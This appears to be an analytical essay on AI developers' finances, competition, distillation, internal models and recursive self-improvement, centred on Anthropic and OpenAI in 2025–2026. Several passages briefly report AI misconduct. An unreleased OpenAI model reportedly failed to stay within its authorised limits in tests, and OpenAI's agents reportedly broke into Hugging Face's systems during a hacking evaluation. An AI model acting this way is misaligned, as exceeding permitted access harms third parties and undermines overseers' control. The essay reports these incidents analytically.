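The weak point of this calculation is that m changes. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its May funding round, and its value had risen by 55% by November, while its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Investors in May had evidently expected much of that growth. They can also invest before a company has significant revenue, as Anthropic's early backers did, and some laboratories have raised large sums without a product. Sales can meet or fall short of investors'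 expectations, and a bad year could lower m and R together.

Some investors also have other reasons to buy shares. Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, and much of Anthropic's compute spending goes to companies that own its shares. A chip maker might invest partly to secure a customer. A supplier's investment depends less on Claude's sales than a pension fund's would, though it still depends on someone eventually making a profit.

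Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and similar instruments. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it had promised to the lenders. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, even though no cash left the company.

### Why the accounts do not settle the value of r

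The formula for the revenue loop uses r, the return on each development dollar. Development pays for itself when r reaches 1, but different ways of calculating r from Anthropic's accounts give answers both above and below 1.

Suppose first that Anthropic reinvested everything it had left from sales. The $10.8 billion left in the first half of 2026 was about 1.8 times the $5.93 billion spent on research compute in the same months. But customers in 2026 were paying for models that Anthropic had developed earlier, and the $10.8 billion was 9 times the research compute of a year before, $1.20 billion. Neither ratio includes researchers' pay. If we count all of the other $5.5 billion in costs as development, along with the $5.93 billion of compute, the ratio is 0.94. That is too low to the extent that some of those costs were for lawyers and offices.

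All three figures are averages, but r in the formula is what an extra dollar of development brings in. If Anthropic had spent 10% less on research in 2025, its revenue in 2026 might have been 2% lower or 50% lower. Customers who always want the best model can leave quickly when a rival overtakes it. thezvi blames the slower growth in the third quarter partly on such customers leaving, because customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If so, the last dollars of the research budget may bring in far more than the average dollar. But sales also depend on the sales staff, the cloud companies that resell Claude and businesses' general interest in AI, and the accounts don't show how much revenue came from these rather than from better models.

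The share of the leftover money that Anthropic reinvests is unknown too. Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026) describes a company strategy that includes reinvesting revenue in research, staff and computing infrastructure, but gives no proportion. Customers' and investors' money goes into the same accounts, so nobody can trace a training run to one or the other. The founders can probably keep reinvestment high if they want to. Under the prospectus, they have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so other shareholders would find it hard to force the company to pay dividends instead.

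Some of the revenue probably comes from other developers' research budgets. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These probably include AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. That share of nine months' revenue is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Sales to these laboratories add to Anthropic's research budget and may also improve rivals' models, but a value of r for Anthropic alone would not include the second effect.

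### Customers and researchers need the same chips

Sales can also slow research, because a chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so each chip it assigns to customers is one that its researchers could have used.

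The research share nevertheless grew while sales were booming. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that training, research and internal use took about half of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and about two thirds a year later. The share used to serve paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. Some of this drop came from more efficient models, which need less compute for each answer. But Anthropic left customer demand unmet while it used most of its chips for other work, so it seems to have protected research at the expense of immediate sales.

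Serving customers would hold back research more if the developer took compute from research to do it. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for customers and 70 for research. Customer demand then rises to 40 units, and no more chips are available for a year. If the developer meets the demand, research drops to 60 units, a cut of one seventh. If it turns the new customers away, research stays at 70, but the developer loses revenue that could have paid for more chips later.

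According to Anthropic's figures, each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in $6.84 of revenue. About $4.50 of that was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At unchanged prices, a unit of compute moved from research to serving could therefore pay for roughly four or five units later. Research would lose the compute immediately, but the gain may take more than a year to arrive because developers order most capacity long in advance. The gain would also be smaller if the additional customers paid less than the average customer, or if the money were spent on something else.

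A developer can shorten the wait by renting chips at short notice, but that is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion this way in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, and expects to use more short-term compute in the near future. At the higher price, each dollar from customers buys less research. Without those rentals, though, Anthropic would have had to turn away more customers, cut research or both.

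Paid and free use together took at most about a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If the company had stopped serving customers, it could have briefly increased its research compute by up to about half with the same chips. It would then have had to pay for those chips from its reserves and whatever investors were still willing to provide.

Higher revenue buys less additional research for the industry than it does for one company. Chip factories take years to build, so when several developers have more money at once, some of the extra money only bids up the price of the same chips. A developer with strong sales can take capacity from one with weak sales, which speeds up its own research but slows the other's. Total research grows only as manufacturers produce more chips or developers do more with the ones they have.

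## Does releasing a product make rivals move faster?

Rivals often respond to a successful AI release within weeks, mostly by launching or improving their own products. It is harder to show that their strongest models also arrive sooner, because a new model takes much longer to develop and rivals are usually working on one already.

### Four effects of a release

A release can push rivals to move faster in four ways. It proves that something is possible, so a laboratory that doubted a method has less reason to hesitate. It takes customers from rivals, or threatens to. It changes what investors will pay for the releasing company and its competitors. It also gives other developers access to the model's outputs, which they can use to train their own models.

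A company has to release a product to take customers from rivals or to let them copy its model's outputs, though a free product is enough for copying. Even without a product, a research paper or a test score can prove that something is possible, and investors react to those as well. These effects can also work against each other, since a company that loses customers has more reason to improve its model but less money to do so.

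### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why competitors might take risks to win, using a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

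A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 start at the same level of safety, s, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Each additional win is worth s, so the team gains sε. But the half of the time it would have won anyway is now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss when s is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting safety until s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. With n teams, safety settles at µ/(en), or at 1 if that is higher than 1.

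Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

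In these examples, disaster is more likely with more teams and more enmity, and least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When all teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses safety Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity, so it takes more precautions when its lead is larger. A release that shows rivals how close they are could therefore raise or lower the risk. It might also attract new teams, which usually raises the risk. A public demonstration would have the same effects without any sales.

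The model is about precautions, though, and explains little about pace. In it, capabilities are fixed, so no team can speed up by hiring researchers or buying chips. There is also only one race with one winner, whereas a real AI company in second place can keep selling and try again with its next release.

### When competition discourages innovation

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) examined how competition affects innovation in ordinary industries by comparing the intensity of competition with the number of US patents British firms obtained. It found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls (an inverted U).

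Their explanation depends on how much a firm would gain by innovating. Suppose a firm with a technological lead earns 100 and the firm behind it earns nothing. Two level firms earn 40 each if competition is mild, but only 10 each if it is fierce and they undercut each other's prices. Moving ahead is then worth 60 to a level firm under mild competition and 90 under fierce competition. Catching up is worth 40 to a lagging firm under mild competition and only 10 under fierce competition. Competition thus encourages neck-and-neck firms to innovate and discourages laggards, as Aghion and colleagues put it. Fiercer competition also leaves fewer firms level with each other, so the discouragement eventually outweighs the encouragement.

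If AI works the same way, a release should do most to speed up developers nearly level with the releasing company, and it might lead distant followers to give up. The result may not carry over, because patents are a loose measure of progress and AI developers have been able to spend investors' money for years before making a profit. Followers can also catch up more cheaply than in many other industries by training on the leader's outputs.

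### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google's management soon declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. A New York Times report, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, said that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users. On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a chatbot called Bard (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

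Google probably learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible, since its own chatbot, Bard, ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model it had presented in 2021. It did learn that the public wanted a chatbot and might use one instead of a search engine. According to Goldman (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search.

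The release therefore quickly changed what Google put on sale, but its effect on the strongest models is less clear. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT's release. The excitement over ChatGPT could have brought Google and Anthropic more staff and money in that time, but both were already developing large models before the release.

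### The forecasts OpenAI commissioned for GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate how the launch would affect its competitors. The *GPT-4 System Card* calls the concern "acceleration risk", which covers lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and the earlier arrival of advanced AI. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions and asked them how the launch's timing, publicity and method of commercialisation might change indicators of this risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

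OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, and it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay. OpenAI also warned that a quiet launch achieves less when a model offers new abilities that people can easily try. ChatGPT fits this pattern, since it became famous even though OpenAI had introduced it modestly as a "research preview".

OpenAI called the method experimental and did not report in the system card how large the forecasters expected the effects to be. Nobody can check the predictions, because there was no later, quieter launch to compare with the real one. The predictions still gave OpenAI reason to think its launch date would affect how fast others moved.

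### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years later, OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on several industry tests. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* that Gemini had gained 200 million users in three months. PPC Land reports that the new model also caused Google's share price to rise sharply. OpenAI was thus under pressure from both customers and investors.

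On 1 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent his staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he also told them to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The new model scored 153.8 on Epoch AI's index, just above Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) and well above its predecessor, GPT-5.1 (149.8).

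Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). The dates support her, because the ten days between the code red memo and the release were far too short to develop a frontier model. At most, the memo could have brought forward the release or sped up the final work on the model.

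The memo's effect on priorities is clearer. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* describes it as an instruction to improve the models before adding advertisements to ChatGPT, which meant postponing a source of revenue. But OpenAI also postponed agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to improve its everyday chatbot. Competition redirected OpenAI's effort as well as increasing it, and some of the postponed projects might have advanced AI more than the work that replaced them.

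### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the short stays as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

The count overstates how often the lead passed between companies. GPT-5 took first place from o3-pro and then lost it to GPT-5 Pro, but all three are OpenAI models. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, shows 12 changes between laboratories over a longer period. Epoch AI also treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. For example, GPT-5's score is 150, but its plausible range is about 147 to 156.

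Models can also lose the top spot quickly without fast progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. A single company with no rivals would produce the same median stay at the top if it released a slightly better model every seven weeks.

Epoch AI gives a slower rate, 6 points a year, for models that do not "reason", or work through a problem at length before answering. The faster rate began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, so a new technique is a more direct explanation for it than a sudden increase in competition. Competition may still have helped sustain the pace. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, its rivals had good reason to build their own.

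### Why a short lead encourages early release

In June 2026 the US government was restricting access to the newest models. Evans (2026) reports that Anthropic could offer its latest ones only to a list of about 100 American companies and government agencies. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), arguing that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay uses up some of that time.

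The argument depends on rivals determining when the premium ends. Suppose a new model can earn an extra $100 million a week until a rival matches it 20 weeks from now. If the developer releases it today, it earns an extra $2 billion. If it waits four weeks, it earns $1.6 billion, because the rival's model still arrives on the same date. A developer without rivals would still earn the full $2 billion, but four weeks later. Competition therefore turns a delay into a permanent loss, which makes extra safety testing before release more expensive.

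Ball has announced that he is joining OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the question (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). Prices partly support his view. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, notes that GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026 at twice the price of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor. Customers were evidently willing to pay more for the newest models. Later in the year, Willison found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had identical prices, each 20% below its predecessor's. This looks like competition pushing down margins, although the models may also have become cheaper to run.

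A short premium period gives a company a reason to release a finished model quickly, and perhaps to train the next one sooner, since a new model starts a new premium period. But if the period became too short for anyone to recover the cost of training, investors would have less reason to fund frontier models, which would be the falling side of the inverted U.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

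Competition can also affect a company's willingness to stop training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

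The reason is that if a company pauses without a lead, a rival moves ahead, and the rival may be less careful. In the race model, too, the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. But if several companies are close together and all reason this way, none will pause first. The new policy did not end all delays. Anthropic later disclosed that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns.

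This is the most direct evidence among these cases that rivalry affects decisions about development as well as products. It does not show that sales are the cause, because Anthropic's condition concerns how far ahead it is, and a rival with a strong model could close that gap even if it had not released the model.

### Training on a rival's outputs

The most useful outputs for distillation are worked solutions, because the model being trained learns the stronger model's steps as well as its answers. Martens (2025) explains in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* that a developer can obtain such solutions far more cheaply from another model than from human experts. He cites one team that fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 worked solutions. Martens also thinks the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably used outputs from OpenAI's o1 to train R1, the reasoning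 model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

Developers have published few figures on how common distillation is, and Anthropic has not said how much of its revenue from customers who broke its terms came from distillation.

Distillation helps a follower most if it already has a good model. The low cost DeepSeek reported for R1 covered only the fine-tuning, not the pre-training of the underlying model. Research that Martens cites found that a student model learns less well from a teacher model that is too far ahead of it. A developer with a weak model therefore cannot reach the frontier just by copying the best one.

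Distillation alone narrows the gap without advancing the frontier, because the student mostly learns to do what the teacher can already do. It can still advance the frontier indirectly. A follower that has caught up cheaply can train its model further on tasks with automatic checks, and may then overtake the leader. The leader has to improve its model or protect its outputs if it wants to keep charging more. But copying also reduces what the leader can expect to earn from an expensive new model, which weakens its reason to train one. Martens presents this as a dilemma for governments, since allowing distillation favours competition and preventing it favours investment.

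Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. Distillation is one possible reason for the small gap. Open-weight developers also read published research and make their own discoveries, and nobody has measured how far behind they would be without access to the leaders' outputs.

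R1 also shows that share prices can be a poor guide to the effect of a release. Its release wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market because investors feared that cheap models would make huge data centres unnecessary, but the large technology companies increased their spending on AI infrastructure.

### Rivalry without sales

Much of the rivalry between AI developers would continue even if they stopped selling their models. Researchers want to be first, and they learn from each other's publications. Martens notes that DeepSeek showed openly with R1 what OpenAI had been doing secretly with its own reasoning models. Other laboratories could learn from that without buying anything. Governments also compete for military and economic advantage. OpenAI's analysis for GPT-4 listed several causes of acceleration that don't require customers, including government innovation policies, informal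 alliances between states and know-how shared between scientists. However, the analysis predicted that GPT-4's own international effect would come mainly through greater demand for competing products in other countries.

The American restrictions of June 2026 showed how release can slow without slowing development. After the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 26, 2026* (2026) relayed the objection that this would slow how fast laboratories release models but not how fast they train them. The models inside the laboratories would then pull further ahead of those the public can use.

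Rivals would also know less about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives mixed results on whether this would make the race safer. If teams still know their own capability, hiding their rivals' capability makes no difference in the examples where enmity (e) is 1, and makes disaster more likely in the one where it is 0.5. Secrecy lowers the risk when enmity is high and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Teams in the model also know the range of capabilities their rivals might have, but a real laboratory or government may overestimate how far ahead a secretive rival is and hurry to catch up.

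Without sales, rivals would have as much reason to compete, but many would have less money to do it unless a government funded them. If only one country ended sales, developers elsewhere would keep their revenue and could take the customers its developers lost. This is one reason people who call for a slowdown usually want rivals to slow down together.

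## Can models keep improving without being sold?

Several laboratories have built leading AI models while selling little or nothing, so development doesn't strictly require sales. But someone has to pay for it, and few backers would now fund frontier development without expecting a product. Developers that already have money and chips can also use their models internally to build better ones, and a limit on sales would not stop that.

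### Laboratories with little to sell

| Laboratory | Who paid | What it achieved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, before 2022 | Google, which bought it in 2014 | AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go (2016), and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins (2020) | Merged with another Google laboratory in 2023 and builds Google's Gemini models |
| OpenAI, before ChatGPT | Donors, then Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 | GPT-2, GPT-3 and the main training of GPT-4 | $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 |
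| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder | The V3 and R1 models | Sells access cheaply and publishes its models' weights |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, about $3 billion by 2025 | No public model | Valued at $32 billion in 2025 without a product |

GPT-4 is the clearest case of a model developed with little revenue from sales. OpenAI finished its main training in August 2022, three months before releasing ChatGPT, and the model later led Epoch AI's index for almost a year. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, but those sales were small compared with Microsoft's investment. In the formula for the revenue loop, laboratories like OpenAI relied on E, the outside money, with r close to zero.

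DeepSeek depended less on customers than on the trading profits of its parent, High-Flyer, and the thousands of AI chips High-Flyer had already bought. But if DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's o1, as Martens suspects, it still depended on OpenAI having put o1 on sale.

Safe Superintelligence is the purest test, because its founder, Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built a system far more capable than people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that his company was less outmatched than it looked, since rivals spend much of their computing power and staff time on products. He also said that it might release something earlier than planned. His argument has weakened since then, because most of Anthropic's compute now goes to research. Anthropic also spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which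 the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised by the interview would last less than a month. Safe Superintelligence has no public model, so outsiders can't judge what it has achieved with its money.

Google and Meta don't need to sell AI models to pay for them. In 2024 Google's parent made a net profit of about $100 billion and Meta about $62 billion, mostly from advertising. Either sum is at least twice the roughly $31 billion that Anthropic had spent in total by June 2026. But both companies expect AI to protect or enlarge the businesses that pay for it. If AI had no commercial use, they would have less reason to invest in it, even if they could still afford to.

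### Models that stay inside the company

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer program can check, though OpenAI warned the others might contain errors. A model can evidently do advanced research before anyone outside the company has access to it.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company reportedly kept the underlying base model for further reinforcement learning, which would mean that shelving the release did not end work on the model.

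The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. These models show that a developer can keep improving its models, and benefit from them, without selling the newest ones. But sales of earlier models helped pay for all three, so they don't show that a company could do without customers.

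### How a model helps build its successor

Much of the work of building a large model is routine. Engineers connect software, debug it, choose the settings for a training run and test ideas on small models before using them on a large one. A model that can program can do part of this work. If the next model is better at programming and research, it can do more of the work on its own successor. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means the extreme case, in which a model designs and builds its successor with no human involvement.

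Mint describes two early examples. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up much of training. This sped up the training of Gemini by 1%. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try to speed up the training of a small chatbot, which he had already cut to just over two hours. The agent cut it to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes in five more, 18% less than his own best. Karpathy found none of its changes particularly novel, but he had missed them. His chatbot was only about as capable as the 2019 model GPT-2, so the experiment is little evidence of how an agent would do with a frontier model.

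Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. In about 90% of the work, Claude does at least large parts under close direction. It does none of the work completely autonomously, though Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August.

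Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so errors in Claude's judgment could affect the result. Progress may also depend mostly on the work outside the 26%. If Claude leads the routine tasks while people choose which ideas to pursue, that share could double without the next model arriving much sooner.

The same tools also serve customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, went on sale in February 2025, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than four fifths of Anthropic's code. Revenue from programmers gave the company a reason to improve the same skills its researchers needed. It would probably have wanted those skills anyway, but with fewer customers it might have spent less on them.

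### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their findings, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

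According to METR, the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

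Both numbers could be quite inaccurate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved most, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

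Employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which seems hard to square with a pace that only doubled. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. But even if the employees were right, the overall effect could be much smaller, because a project also includes work that the model does not speed up. If a share p of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

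1 / ((1 − p) + p/12).

At p = 0.55, the factor is about 2. Even if the model did its part instantly, the factor would rise only to about 2.2, because the other 45% would still take as long as before. That 45% might include waiting for chips, running long experiments and deciding what to try next. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would block further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

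The estimated pace of progress depends heavily on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. This may partly explain the contrast with Epoch AI's index of public models, where the top score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. If internal models are pulling ahead, the products on sale are becoming a poorer guide to the pace of development.

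Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

### What Anthropic told investors

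Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so more staff or chips alone would not count. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

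Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| September | System card (test report) for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
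| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The last statement is based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on the behaviour of current models. In the same amendment, Anthropic deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the change between the two amendments similarly.

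Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two system cards concern what Anthropic had seen by then, while the second amendment concerns what it expects. It makes sense to act on expectations, because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research is already done. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so readers don't know which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

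The measurements were also close to the threshold. thezvi reports that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated that the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.9 and 2 to matter much.

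Claude could meet the threshold without being able to build its successor alone. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for this work without meaningful human oversight. A prospectus is also an unusual place for a scientific judgment. Companies list risks there partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned, which encourages early warnings. Such a warning could also make the company's technology look more valuable.

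### When the loop would sustain itself

Doubling the pace of progress once is different from making progress that keeps getting faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced on METR's website, models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. A much simpler calculation than the paper's shows what the answer depends on.

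Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months. Each later improvement of the same size needs h times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas go first. Each new model also makes research g times as fast. After n improvements, the next one takes

12 × (h/g)ⁿ months.

If h is 1.3 and g is 1.2, successive improvements take 12, 13 and about 14 months. Progress slows even though AI helps at every step. If g is 1.5 instead, the improvements take 12, 10.4 and 9 months, so progress speeds up. When g = h, progress keeps a steady pace because the help from each new model exactly makes up for the growing difficulty.

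With g at 1.5, the formula fits an unlimited number of improvements into 90 months, which can't happen. Experiments need chips and electricity, and the supply of these can't keep growing faster and faster. Compute is the most important physical limit that Mint lists. Even a loop with no human researchers would therefore need money, from customers or someone else. METR's data show that research at Anthropic has sped up, but one measured increase isn't enough to determine whether g is above h.

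### What a limit on sales would do

A limit that applied only to sales could speed up research at first, because researchers and the models that assist them could use the chips that had served customers. A rich company could pay for those chips from its reserves for a while. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 under its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of its November share sales, total about $250 billion, three and a half times that amount.

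Salaries and new orders would use up the reserves sooner than this comparison suggests, so a permanent ban would eventually slow Anthropic down, and much more than it would slow Google. A ban on selling only the newest models would be weaker still, because it would leave the revenue from older models in place and give developers more reason to use the new ones themselves.

Rules that apply only at release have a similar gap, since a company can use a model to speed up research for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic has begun to restrict this use voluntarily. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company postponed the internal deployment of a frontier model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a new rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the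 next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that safety research is exempt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters because Anthropic finished its internal Models 2, 3 and 4 only a month or two apart. During a 14-day wait, its researchers would keep using the previous model and lose only two weeks of the new one's extra help. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would often finish a successor before the wait ended, so its researchers would usually be working with a model one or two generations behind the best. The longer wait would weaken the loop without taking any existing product off the market.

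## Can a company keep selling its models after it stops training new ones?

A company can stop training for a few weeks without interrupting its products, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Whether it could keep selling its models for years without training new ones depends largely on its contracts. Anthropic's models bring in several times what they cost to run, but the company has ordered far more computing capacity than its present sales could pay for.

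### What stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and later allowed these tasks again case by case (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It also halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, adding that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted this run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

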